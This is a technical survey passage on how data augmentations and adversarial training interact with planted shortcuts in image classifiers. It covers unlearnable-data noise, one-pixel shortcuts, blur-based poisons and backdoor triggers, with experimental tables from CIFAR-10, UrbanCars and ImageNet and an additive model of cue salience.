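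A short argument explains the result for EM noise. Suppose the protector has added noise δᵤ with no value above 8/255. One of the perturbations available to the trainer's search is −δᵤ, which restores the original photograph x. The worst perturbation must raise the loss at least as much as this one does, so

max over δ of L(f(x + δᵤ + δ), y) ≥ L(f(x), y).

If training makes the adversarial loss on the altered photograph small, the loss on the original photograph must be small too. Tao and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Provable Defense Against Delusive Poisoning*. When alterations are limited in size, the adversarial loss on the altered data is an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the original data. The trainer does not need to know what the noise looks like, or even whether there is any.

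The guarantee has two gaps. Ten gradient steps only approximate the worst perturbation, and may miss the one that removes the noise. The inequality also does not determine how small the left side can become. If the network can't classify the perturbed images well, the upper limit is high and the guarantee is weak.

### Why the pixel survives

The same argument fails for OPS because the change is too large to cancel. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (Kim and Sandoval-Segura, 2024) reports that on CIFAR-10, the largest change OPS makes to any value in an image averages 0.68, almost 22 times the budget of 8/255. Even if the search moves the pixel straight back towards its original colour, about 95% of the change remains.

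Core features are much more vulnerable than the pixel, because many small changes across the object can add up. The loss of about 11 points on clean data gives some idea of how large the effect is. Adversarial training makes the object a less reliable cue but hardly affects the pixel, so the pixel becomes the most robust cue available.

*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) found that adversarially trained networks rely mainly on low spatial frequencies, the broad patterns of light and dark in an image. Keeping only the central 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 frequency components lowered a small network's accuracy from 76.67% to 74.18%. This reliance need not make a network overlook a single pixel, because an isolated pixel's energy is spread evenly over all frequencies. The same filter would reduce the pixel's peak to a quarter, so a change of 0.68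 would become a soft spot with a peak of 0.17, still more than five times the budget.

### Combining it with the other augmentations

The fall from 15.56% to 11.08% is too small to prove that adversarial training strengthens the pixel shortcut, since results from different laboratories often vary by as much. The combinations that Wu and colleagues tried are better evidence (clean test accuracy in %):

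| Other augmentation | OPS, without adversarial training | OPS, with it | EM noise, with it | Clean data, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.56 | 11.08 | 83.02 | 82.72 |
| Mixup | 33.13 | 10.97 | 86.71 | 87.90 |
| Cutout | 61.68 | 24.60 | 84.24 | 84.58 |
| RandAugment | 71.18 | 44.86 | 85.06 | 85.50 |

Adding adversarial training lowered accuracy on OPS data by 22 points with Mixup, 37 with Cutout and 26 with RandAugment. Accuracy on clean data fell by 7 to 10 points, so most of the decline on OPS data must come from greater reliance on the shortcut pixel. On EM noise, all three combinations came within about a point of their accuracy on clean data.

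The size of the loss with Cutout is surprising, because Cutout hides the pixel in up to a quarter of the images and adversarial training does not need many images without a shortcut. When Fu and colleagues trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10, all of it clean, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was still 79.41%. So a shortage of images without the pixel is unlikely to explain the 24.60%. Perhaps, as may happen with Cutout alone, the network learns to use the object only when it finds a blank square, which a budget of 8/255 can't remove. Testing the network on clean images with a mask added would show whether this is right.

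The order of the steps could also matter. When Huang, Tao and colleagues added Mixup to adversarial training, accuracy on clean data fell from 74.91% to 73.98% if they blended images that were already adversarial, and to 62.66% if they blended clean images first. With Cutout, the order made almost no difference (69.72% and 70.10%). Their network was much smaller than a ResNet-18, which may be why Mixup lowered accuracy in both orders, whereas Wu and colleagues saw it rise by five points.

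### Budgets measured in ℓ2

An ℓ∞ budget favors OPS because it limits the change to each value separately, whereas an ℓ2 budget lets the search concentrate its changes on a few values. The two shortcuts have almost the same maximum ℓ2 size: √3 ≈ 1.73 for OPS, when it changes one pixel completely, and (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74 for EM noise.

Real perturbations are usually smaller. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured average ℓ2 sizes of 1.07 for OPS and 1.49 for EM noise. If only ℓ2 size mattered, OPS should be slightly easier to break than EM noise.

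Wu and colleagues tested three ℓ2 budgets (clean test accuracy in %):

| ℓ2 budget | Clean data | EM noise | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 94.01 | 19.58 | 15.56 |
| 0.5 | 87.68 | 71.00 | 43.26 |
| 1 | 82.58 | 81.75 | 50.29 |
| 2 | 73.45 | 74.51 | 73.70 |

With a budget of 2, the search can cancel either perturbation completely, and both shortcuts lose their effect, as the inequality predicts. Adversarial training can therefore defeat a local shortcut if the budget is large enough and measured in a suitable norm. Even the smallest ℓ2 budget raised accuracy on OPS data by 28 points. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 concentrated on one pixel can change each of its colour values by 0.29, about nine times as much as the ℓ∞ budget allows, although the ℓ∞ budget permits a larger total change across the image, up to 1.74 in the ℓ2 norm.

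However, a budget of 2 lowers accuracy on clean data by more than 20 points. The 73.70% it achieves on OPS is only slightly better than RandAugment's 71.18% and worse than the 79.70% from RandAugment with Cutout.

At the two smaller budgets, adversarial training counters EM noise much more effectively than OPS. With a budget of 1, accuracy on EM data comes within a point of the clean result, even though the budget is only about two thirds of the noise's average ℓ2 size. Accuracy on OPS data remains 32 points below the clean result, even though the same budget is nearly as large as the average pixel change. Something other than ℓ2 size must therefore make OPS more resistant to adversarial training.

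One possible explanation is that the pixel is hard for the adversarial search to remove. The search has to use almost its whole budget on the pixel's three values, out of 3,072 in the image. An ℓ2 search usually divides its budget in proportion to the gradient, so some of it goes to the object. Noise is easier to weaken because it is spread over the image, so a change almost anywhere can reduce the evidence it provides. In this respect, the pixel's small size seems to help it survive adversarial training, as Wu and colleagues suggest.

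The averages may also hide large differences between classes. Because the change to the pixel is nearly the same throughout a class, a search with a budget of 1 might cancel it in almost all images of some classes and almost none of the others. An overall accuracy of about 50% would then average over recovered and unrecovered classes. Per-class accuracy would show this, but Wu and colleagues report only the total.

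### A shortcut that is global and large

EM noise and OPS differ in both extent and size, so comparing them can't separate the effects of extent and size. A shortcut that is large and covers the whole image makes this possible. *CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) creates one by blurring the images in each class with that class's own random 3 × 3 filter. One of the filter's nine weights is 1, and the others lie between 0 and 0.3. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours, and dividing by the largest value brings the result back into the normal range. The filters are kept secret, and the method needs no neural network.

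Several tests show that networks learn the type of blur. A ResNet-18 scored 90.47% on clean images when all classes had the same blur in training, but 18.48% when each class had a different blur. The network trained with a different blur for each class scored 99.91% on test images with the matching blur, and 2.53% when each class had the next class's blur.

CUDA's changes are far larger than those of EM noise. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured an average ℓ2 norm of 6.63, and the largest change to any value in an image averaged 0.54. Adversarial training should break CUDA as easily as EM noise if the outcome depends on the spatial extent of the changes, but CUDA should remain effective, as OPS does, if it depends on their size.

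| Shortcut | Extent | Average largest change | Accuracy with Cutout (%) | Accuracy with adversarial training at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM noise | Whole image | 0.03 | 25.83 | 83.02 |
| CUDA | Whole image | 0.54 | 25.80 | 32.85 |
| OPS | One pixel | 0.68 | 61.68 | 11.08 |

The first two rows have almost the same result under Cutout but very different results under adversarial training. Extent therefore predicts the effect of Cutout, while size predicts the effect of adversarial training much better than extent does. The CUDA figures come from a different laboratory, but that is far from enough to explain a 50-point gap. The term "global augmentation" is therefore a poor guide to which shortcuts adversarial training breaks, since it only describes which pixels the training changes.

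With CUDA, accuracy falls as the budget grows, which is the opposite of the trend with EM noise. Accuracy was 44.40% with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, 32.85% with 8/255 and 19.32% with 16/255. Larger budgets make the object harder to learn, while the blur remains easy to recognise. Part of the decline occurs because adversarial training ordinarily lowers accuracy, and does so more at larger budgets.

Training at 4/255 partly restores accuracy even though that budget is tiny compared with the measured 0.54, probably because that figure overstates the size of the cue. Some of the change in a CUDA image is blur and altered brightness that all classes share, which doesn't help the network predict the label. To mislead the network, the adversarial search only has to make one class's blur look more like another's, and this may take a much smaller change than restoring the original picture. With ℓ2 budgets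 of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, accuracy was 39.05%, 51.19% and 51.14%, so the benefit seems to level off at about 51% accuracy.

Sadasivan and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training designed for blur, which searches for harmful filters instead of harmful noise. Accuracy was between 38.48% and 46.21%, depending on the size of the filter. The images still contain the object, however, and Kim and Sandoval-Segura reached 78.53% by sharpening each training image by a random amount and keeping only the lowest 30% of its frequencies. Sharpening alone reached only 29.01%, and removing the higher frequencies alone reached 37.48%.

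Testing a faint shortcut confined to a small area would complete the comparison. The class-wise noise that Huang and colleagues put on a 16 × 16 patch would be suitable, because it is a strong cue but changes no pixel value by more than 8/255. The inequality holds whatever area the noise covers, so adversarial training at 8/255 should break this shortcut too.

High contrast doesn't guarantee that a local shortcut will keep its full effect under adversarial training. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) attached tiny, visible stickers to all the training images. According to the results in their code repository, *Poison adv training*, the stickers lowered accuracy under adversarial training at 4/255 from 88.78% to 70.30%. This effect is clear but far weaker than that of OPS at 8/255.

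### How much budget the noise requires

A budget as large as the noise is sufficient to cancel it, but a smaller one often works. Zhu and colleagues tested four budgets on several kinds of noise. All of these keep every change within 8/255 except autoregressive noise, which has an ℓ2 limit instead. A ResNet-18 gave the following results (clean test accuracy in %):

| Noise | Standard | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
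|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| EM | 24.17 | 52.81 | 84.29 | 85.42 | 84.57 |
| Autoregressive (AR) | 17.41 | 92.45 | 89.81 | 87.09 | 84.54 |
| Game-theoretic (GUE) | 12.04 | 17.66 | 71.21 | 86.54 | 84.37 |
| Robust EM (REM) | 22.94 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 | 85.99 |
| Stable (SEM) | 14.78 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 | 85.99 |
| Entangled features (EntF) | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |
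| Low mutual information (MI-UE) | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 |

For EM noise, most of the recovery happens at budgets below 4/255, half the size of the noise. Fu and colleagues found an even sharper transition, with accuracy rising from 13.20% under standard training to 22.08% at 1/255, 71.43% at 2/255, 87.71% at 3/255 and 88.62% at 4/255. On CIFAR-100, a budget of 1/255 raised accuracy from 1.60% to 71.47%, close to the 71.90% from clean data.

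The adversarial search only has to weaken the noise until it no longer separates the classes reliably. Autoregressive noise is the clearest case, because a budget of 2/255 makes it harmless. Its cue is an exact relation between neighbouring values, and a filter that detects it gives zero for the right class. Very small changes can spoil this relation while leaving most of the noise in place. The budget needed therefore depends on the smallest change that makes the cue ambiguous, which can be far smaller than the noise itself.

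A trainer who suspects EM noise would do best with the smallest perturbation budget that defeats it, because accuracy on clean data falls steadily as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10 that budget is about 4/255. Fu and colleagues reached 88.62% accuracy with it, which is within a point of the clean result at the same budget and several points above the results at 8/255.

### Noise designed to resist adversarial training

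Fu and colleagues designed robust error-minimising noise (REM) to keep the loss low even after the trainer has perturbed the image. Its objective has three levels:

min over θ of the average of [ min over δᵤ of max over δₐ of L(f(x + δᵤ + δₐ), y) ], with ‖δᵤ‖∞ ≤ ρᵤ and ‖δₐ‖∞ ≤ ρₐ.

The protector chooses the noise δᵤ, and δₐ is the perturbation expected from the trainer. If ρₐ is at least as large as ρᵤ, the trainer can cancel any noise, and by the inequality the protector gains nothing. Fu and colleagues therefore made ρᵤ larger than ρₐ, with ρᵤ = 8/255 and ρₐ at most 4/255 in their main experiments.

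The noise also has to withstand ordinary crops and flips. For every update, Fu and colleagues apply several random transformations to the image, find the worst perturbation for each, and average the resulting gradients. With ρₐ = 4/255 and adversarial training at 4/255, noise made without this averaging had almost no effect. Accuracy was 89.41%, compared with 48.16% with the averaging and 89.51% on clean data. Sadasivan and colleagues found that producing REM noise for CIFAR-10 takes 22.6 hours, compared with 0.4 hours for EM noise.

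REM works as long as the trainer's budget is no more than about half that of the noise. At 4/255, three laboratories measured accuracies of 48.16%, 39.45% and 51.42%, all far below the clean result of nearly 90%. At 6/255 or 8/255, the noise loses almost all of its effect. An ℓ2 budget of 0.75 also defeats it, raising accuracy to 79.65%. Even at 4/255, the effect depends on the network. REM noise generated with a ResNet-18 left a DenseNet-121 at 81.48%, less than two points below its clean result. The trainer can also choose a larger budget, because the protector has to publish the images first.

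Entangled features (EntF) is a different approach, designed for when the two budgets are equal. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) alter the images so that different classes resemble each other in a network's internal features. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions. One pushes each image's features away from the average of its own class, and the other pulls them towards the average of the nearest other class.

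With both budgets at 8/255, EntF lowered accuracy under adversarial training by 13.31 points, which Wen and colleagues equate to discarding 83% of the training data. Zhu and colleagues measured a loss of about nine points at the same setting. The effect is moderate but persists as the trainer's budget grows. Under standard training, EntF lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

EntF is consistent with the inequality because it uses the second gap in the guarantee. The protector moves an image by up to 8/255 towards another class, and the trainer's search can then move it by another 8/255, so the training image may end up 16/255 from the original. Such images are hard for the network to classify, so the adversarial loss stays high and the upper limit on the ordinary loss is too high to be useful. EntF therefore works by making the object harder to learn, rather than by giving the network an easier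 cue as a shortcut does.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) proposes a method that is closer to a shortcut. It adds features from an adversarially trained network to the images, always pairing each true class with the same wrong class. Adversarial training still worked well when the noise contained robust features without this consistent pairing. A cue that resists small changes therefore doesn't defeat adversarial training unless it also predicts the label.

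The low-mutual-information noise of Zhu and colleagues has the broadest effect of the noises in the table. Under adversarial training at 6/255, it still limits accuracy to 45.55%, and at 8/255 accuracy is about 15 points below the clean result. Its pixel changes are no larger than those of EM noise, so the limit on how much each pixel can change doesn't determine how well a global cue survives.

### Patch and whole-image backdoors

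The success rates of backdoor attacks again measure reliance on the planted cue, or trigger, more directly. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared a 3 × 3 checkerboard patch with a picture of Hello Kitty blended faintly over the whole image. They put the patch on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and the blended picture on 5%. Most images had no trigger, so the networks had to learn core features as well.

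Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 reduced the success rate of the blended trigger from 98.47% to 4.56%. The patch trigger's success rate instead rose with the budget and was 100% at 12/255, where accuracy on ordinary images had dropped to about 80%. These results agree with those for EM noise and OPS, which also suggested that adversarial training can increase reliance on a conspicuous local cue. The two triggers differ in both contrast and extent, so this experiment, like the earlier comparison, can't separate the effects of these factors.

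At a budget of 16/255, the patch's success rate fell to nearly zero and accuracy to about 70%. Cancellation can't easily explain this, because 16/255 is a small fraction of a checkerboard's contrast. Gao and colleagues conclude that earlier studies that found adversarial training makes backdoors worse used budgets that were too small.

They also tested spatial adversarial training, which searches for small pixel displacements instead of changes in pixel values. It lowered the patch's success rate to 3.03%, with 84.21% accuracy on ordinary images, but the blended trigger's success rate was still about 80%. A small displacement can badly distort a checkerboard but hardly affects a large, smooth picture. RandAugment's rotations and shears may weaken the one-pixel shortcut for a related reason, although they move the pixel at random and much farther.

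To test whether it matters that adversarial changes are chosen against the current network, Gao and colleagues then replaced them with random ones. With random noise that lowered ordinary accuracy to 86.92%, the blended trigger still succeeded 56.86% of the time, compared with 4.56% for adversarial noise at a similar accuracy. The patch trigger succeeded 44.98% of the time with random displacements, compared with 3.03% with adversarial ones. The type of change determines which triggers are vulnerable, and choosing the change against the current network makes it several times more effective for a similar loss of accuracy.

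No single type of adversarial training worked against both triggers without too great a loss of accuracy, so Gao and colleagues combined ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255 with small spatial changes. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rates of all seven triggers they tried, both patches and whole-image patterns, to below 6%. But average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.41% to 81.60%.

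## Images that carry several shortcuts at once

Most of the augmentations discussed so far work much better against one of the two engineered shortcuts than the other. Cutout weakens the single-pixel shortcut but hardly affects EM noise, while adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget counters the noise but not the pixel. Wu and colleagues therefore combined both shortcuts in a dataset called CIFAR-10-S, made by adding EM noise to the CIFAR-10 training set and overwriting one pixel per image as in OPS.

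### Noise and a pixel together

The table shows the clean test accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10-S with each procedure. For comparison, it also shows the lower of the two accuracies that the same procedure reached on EM noise alone and on OPS alone.

| Training procedure | CIFAR-10-S | Lower single-cue result | Cue that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.67 | 15.56 | OPS |
| Mixup | 23.23 | 33.13 | OPS |
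| Cutout | 24.38 | 25.83 | EM noise |
| RandAugment | 39.62 | 51.66 | EM noise |
| RandAugment + Cutout | 33.85 | 36.26 | EM noise |
| Adversarial training | 10.61 | 11.08 | OPS |
| Adversarial training + Mixup | 13.77 | 10.97 | OPS |
| Adversarial training + Cutout | 23.78 | 24.60 | OPS |
| Adversarial training + RandAugment | 46.23 | 44.86 | OPS |

In seven of the nine rows, the procedure's accuracy on the combined images is within three points of its accuracy against the cue it handles worse.

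The case of Cutout suggests why. When the mask hides the pixel in an OPS image, the network can learn only from the object. In a CIFAR-10-S image, the noise is still visible around the mask and is much easier to learn than the object, so hiding the pixel mostly pushes the network towards the noise. Adversarial training has the reverse problem, because it makes the noise ineffective but leaves the pixel in place.

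Mixup and RandAugment are the two exceptions, with accuracy on CIFAR-10-S 10 and 12 points lower, respectively, than with either cue alone. Both methods only partly weaken each cue, and only images in which both cues fail push the network to learn the object. If an augmentation spoiled each cue independently in 30% of images, both would fail in only 9%.

Combining augmentations should help if each one deals with a different cue, but they can also interfere with each other. Adversarial training with RandAugment gave the best result, 46.23%, which is still 39 points below the same procedure on clean data. Adversarial training removes the noise, so RandAugment only has to deal with the pixel, but in the OPS results RandAugment did this less well when adversarial training was added. Adding Cutout to RandAugment also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-S by almost six points, and accuracy fell on EM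 noise alone as well.

An ℓ2 budget of 2, which was enough to counter each cue separately, might avoid this conflict. When two perturbations change different values, the squares of their ℓ2 sizes add up, so two of average size have a combined size of about 1.8, and the budget would usually be enough to cancel both. Training with this budget would again greatly reduce accuracy, even on clean data.

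### Two cues that are usually right

Both cues in CIFAR-10-S always agree with the label during training. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset whose two cues are more natural and agree with the label 95% of the time. Each picture combines a car, a background and a second object to the right of the car. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban cars usually appear in a street scene next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a stop sign, while country cars usually appear on a forest or desert road next to a cow, horse or sheep.

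The two cues, the background and a second object, are independent of each other within a class. Both match the car in 90.25% of the 8,000 training images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25% (20 images). The car fits into a square half as wide as the picture, and the second object into a square a quarter as wide. The object therefore covers at most about 6% of the picture and the background at least two thirds, so the object is a fairly local shortcut and the background a fairly global one.

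Li and colleagues first compute in-distribution accuracy, which weights each group of test images by its frequency in training. They then subtract it from the accuracy on three kinds of test images: those with only the background mismatched, those with only the object mismatched, and those with both mismatched. A gap of zero means that the mismatch does no harm. The results are averages over six runs of a ResNet-50 (gaps in percentage points):

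| Training | Background gap | Object gap | Gap for both | In-distribution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | 97.6 |
| Mixup | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 | 98.3 |
| Cutout | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 | 97.8 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 | 96.6 |
| AugMix | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 | 98.2 |

Under standard training, accuracy drops by 69.2 points, to about 28%, when both cues mismatch, although the drops for each cue alone add up to only 26.5 points. When only one cue mismatches, the other still supports the right answer. Testing one shortcut at a time can therefore badly understate how much a network relies on shortcuts. None of the four methods, including AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of the same picture, comes close to removing the combined drop.

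CutMix has by far the largest effect. It triples the background gap and more than halves the object gap. Li and colleagues attribute the larger background gap to how CutMix sets its labels, in proportion to the area each picture contributes. The background usually takes up most of that area, so the network learns to predict the class from it. A pasted patch may also contain no car, and then the network can predict the patch's share of the label only from the background or the second object.

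The object gap could shrink under CutMix because the network relies more on the background, even if it uses the object as much as before. The background matches the car in all the test images used for the object gap, so a network that relies more on the background also does better on them. CutMix did weaken reliance on the OPS pixel, but the smaller object gap isn't clear evidence that it weakens local cues here too.

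The Mixup and Cutout results are weak evidence of what stronger versions would do. Li and colleagues took their settings from a PyTorch training recipe, with α = 0.2 for Mixup and a probability of 0.1 for Cutout. At these settings, most Mixup images were nearly unmixed, and Cutout presumably left nine out of ten images unchanged.

The trade-off is clearest in methods that correct for one known cue. One of them trains on a smaller set with equal numbers of images from every group. When the images were grouped only by the car and the second object, the object gap went from −11.0 to +2.5 points, but the background gap grew from −15.4 to −60.2 points. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, an arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

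### A watermark in ImageNet

In the same paper, Li and colleagues look for this effect in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because they come from the websites of carton factories. None of the carton images in the validation set has one. The researchers made a test set, ImageNet-W, by laying a semi-transparent Chinese watermark over every validation image. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

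They call this rise the carton gap, and measure reliance on texture and background with other altered versions of ImageNet. The texture gap is the loss of accuracy on pictures repainted in the style of artworks. The background gap is the further loss when an object gets a random background instead of one from its own class. For networks trained from scratch, the figures were:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Carton gap | Texture gap | Background gap |
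|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.13 | +40 | −69.03 | −5.53 |
| Mixup | 76.11 | +38 | −66.81 | −5.06 |
| Cutout | 77.06 | +32 | −69.95 | −5.90 |
| CutMix | 78.58 | +22 | −72.86 | −6.25 |
| AugMix | 77.53 | +36 | −66.38 | −6.42 |
| Repainted images | 60.18 | +52 | −4.32 | −7.81 |

CutMix reduces reliance on the watermark the most, but slightly increases reliance on background and texture. It also increases reliance on background in UrbanCars and in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. On Waterbirds, CutMix lowered accuracy in the worst group from 73.88% to 47.38%, while Mixup and Cutout raised it by one or two points. Mixup did not increase any of the gaps in the ImageNet table, though its improvements are small.

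Training on repainted images removes most of the texture gap but can increase a model's reliance on another cue. Repainting preserves the outlines of the watermark and sometimes makes them stand out more, and the carton gap grows from 40 to 52 points.

Some of the other evidence from ImageNet is weaker. When Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a standard network, all four general augmentations increased at least one gap, but often by very little. Cutout raised the carton gap from 30 to 32 points, a difference of one photograph, because the class has only 50 validation images. The paper also gives two different figures each for Mixup (18.6 and 12.3 points), Cutout and CutMix for the overall loss of accuracy on watermarked images. All six figures are smaller than the loss under standard training, but the order of the three methods is uncertain.

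### An additive rule

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out when removing one shortcut makes things worse. Alavi models an image as a few numbers, one for the core features and one for each shortcut. Each number has a fixed size, and its sign indicates one of two classes. The core's sign is correct with probability *p*, and the sign of shortcut *j* is correct with probability ρⱼ. Given the label, the signs are independent.

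An edit covers a shortcut if it replaces the shortcut's sign with the result of a coin toss and leaves the rest of the image alone. In the basic theory, this happens to every training image. The salience *s* of a cue is its log-odds of being right:

s_core = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and sⱼ = log(ρⱼ / (1 − ρⱼ)).

Because the cues are independent given the label, their log-odds add up, and logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly this sum. A covered shortcut is right half of the time, so its log-odds are log 1 = 0 and it has no influence. For a group of test images in which the core is right and certain shortcuts point to the wrong class, the margin is

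M = s_core + (saliences of uncovered shortcuts that are right) − (saliences of uncovered shortcuts that are reversed).

The classifier gets the group right if M is positive and wrong otherwise.

Suppose the core has a salience of 1.5, which means that it is right about 82% of the time, and shortcuts A and B have a salience of 2 each, or about 88%. The margins are:

| Reversed in the test images | Nothing covered | A covered | A and B covered |
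|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Only A | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Only B | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

With nothing covered, the classifier correctly classifies images where only B is reversed, because A and the core together outweigh B. Covering A removes A's support, and the margin on these images falls from 1.5 to −0.5. It also raises the worst margin, on images where both shortcuts are reversed, from −2.5 to −0.5, but the classifier still gets those images wrong. It therefore fails on two groups instead of one. If B is covered as well, the classifier gets all four groups right.

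Alavi proves the general version. Covering shortcut *j* makes the model misclassify a group it had classified correctly exactly when *j* pointed to the correct class in that group and the old margin was no larger than sⱼ. The worst margin over all groups is s_core minus the saliences of all uncovered shortcuts, so it increases with every shortcut covered. The model classifies every group correctly once s_core exceeds the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts, so covering every shortcut isn't always necessary. With a core salience of 1.5 and shortcut saliences of 2, 1 and 0.4, covering the first shortcut would be enough, because the other two add up to 1.4.

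The same rule holds if the core and the uncovered shortcuts always match the label in training. Their log-odds would then be infinite, so salience becomes the square of the cue's numerical value. Gradient descent tends towards the classifier with the largest margin, which still uses the shortcuts even though the core alone would be enough. Planted cues such as EM noise and the OPS pixel are closer to this case because they always match the label.

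The rule could also explain CutMix's results on UrbanCars. If CutMix's only effect were to make the background more salient, the margin would fall for images with a mismatched background, rise for those with a mismatched object, and fall for those with both. All three gaps changed in these directions. However, Alavi did not test CutMix, and other changes in salience could produce the same pattern.

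### Cats and dogs with four planted cues

To test the theory on a deep network, Alavi added four shortcuts to the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10. Each agrees with the label in 95% of the training images:

- A 4 × 4 patch in the top left corner is white for one class and black for the other.
- A faint tint adds 0.06 to the red or the blue values, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- A border two pixels wide is half-transparent green or magenta.
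- A grating of faint horizontal or vertical stripes covers the whole image, with an amplitude of 0.02.

Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with each of the 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts, using five random seeds, and tested each model on all 16 combinations of right and reversed cues. Random crops and flips changed only the photograph, because the code added the shortcuts afterwards. The loss also had a term that penalised the model for giving different answers to the edited and unedited versions of an image.

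Without any coverage, the network classified 99.2% of test images correctly when the cues were as reliable as in training, but 0.0% in the worst group. Covering all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. This is nearly the highest accuracy the network could reach from the object alone, since with full coverage it reached only 73.0% on images with the usual cues. That is 26 points lower than without coverage, because the network ignored cues that are usually right.

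Worst-group accuracy stayed low when only some of the shortcuts were covered, averaging 0.1% with one covered, 0.7% with two and 6.3% with three. The rule explains this if the core is weaker than each individual shortcut. The best set of three left only the tint uncovered and reached 22.1%, so a barely visible change of colour misled the network on most images in the worst group.

There are 512 combinations of an individual test group, a set of covered shortcuts and one more shortcut to cover. Covering the additional shortcut changed accuracy significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of those changes had the predicted sign. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when the newly covered shortcut had pointed to the correct class and another shortcut, still uncovered, was reversed, as in the example's group with only B reversed.

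One prediction was that once every reversed shortcut in a group was covered, covering another shortcut would not change accuracy, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points on average. Covering the last shortcut caused most of the loss. For some cat images, the core alone leads the network to predict "dog", and the network had classified them correctly only because the remaining shortcuts pointed to "cat". The margin rule doesn't account for these cases because it assumes that the core points to the correct class in the test images.

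Alavi found the same trade-off in a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images with only the watermark reversed. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images with only the background reversed. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered, and 98.2% with both covered.

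A larger experiment used eight shortcuts in the cat and dog images. After Alavi covered four, average accuracy on images with only some of the other four reversed fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Learning to ignore some shortcuts did not make the network ignore the rest. Before any were covered, randomising a single shortcut changed at most 1.3% of predictions, because the other seven outweighed it. Someone who altered one shortcut at a time could easily conclude that the network used none of them.

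### When only some images change

Ordinary augmentation disrupts a shortcut in some images and leaves it intact in others, whereas Alavi's main experiments edit every image. Editing a share *q* of the images changes the probability that a covered shortcut agrees with the label from ρ to (1 − *q*)ρ + *q*/2. For ρ = 0.95, this gives approximately:

| Share of images edited | Agreement with the label | Remaining salience |
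|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 2.94 |
| A quarter | 84% | 1.64 |
| Half | 73% | 0.97 |
| All | 50% | 0 |

When half of the images are edited, the shortcut keeps about a third of its salience. Four such shortcuts would have a combined salience of almost 4, which is more than that of a single shortcut at full strength.

Editing only some of the images weakens both the benefit to the worst group and the harm to the others. When Alavi covered all four shortcuts in half of the cat and dog images, worst-group accuracy was 40.3%, compared with 70.9% when all the images were edited. Accuracy on images with the usual cues was higher under partial editing, at 85.7% compared with 73.0%, because the network still used the shortcuts. In simulations of the linear model, 35% of the predicted losses in individual groups occurred under partial editing, compared with 98% under full editing.

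Without noise, by contrast, the final classifier depends on which combinations of cues occur in training, not on how often, so mixing in unedited images doesn't change it. But gradient descent approaches this classifier very slowly, and real photographs always contain some noise, so a few edited images may not be enough.

### From edits to Cutout and Mixup

Alavi's theorems cover edits that randomise a chosen shortcut and preserve the object. Cutout and Mixup differ from such edits in important ways, so applying the theorems to them is an inference.

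Randomising a cue by coin toss makes it wrong in some images and therefore less reliable. Cutout erases the cue instead, so it stays as reliable as before wherever it is visible. In the logistic version of the model, erasing a shortcut from a random share of images would leave its weight unchanged. In the noiseless version, erasing it from some images would eventually remove its weight, because the remaining cues have to classify those images by themselves. On CIFAR-10-S, those cues are the object and the noise, and both would gain weight. This fits the observation that hiding the pixel mostly leads the network to rely on the noise.

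Mixup hardly fits the definition of an edit, because it changes the label as well as the image. RandAugment fits better, since it can move the OPS pixel to where another class has its pixel, but the pixel often stays near its usual place.

Augmentations can also damage the object. Alavi models the extreme case, in which an edit replaces the object with one from the other class but keeps the old label. If this happens in 10% of images, the salience of a core drops from 1.5 to about 1.1, while that of uncovered shortcuts doesn't change. In the experiment with four covered shortcuts, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3% to 54.7% when 30% of the edits replaced the object this way. Cutout is much milder because it only hides part of an object, but it could also shift the model's reliance from the object toward uncovered shortcuts.

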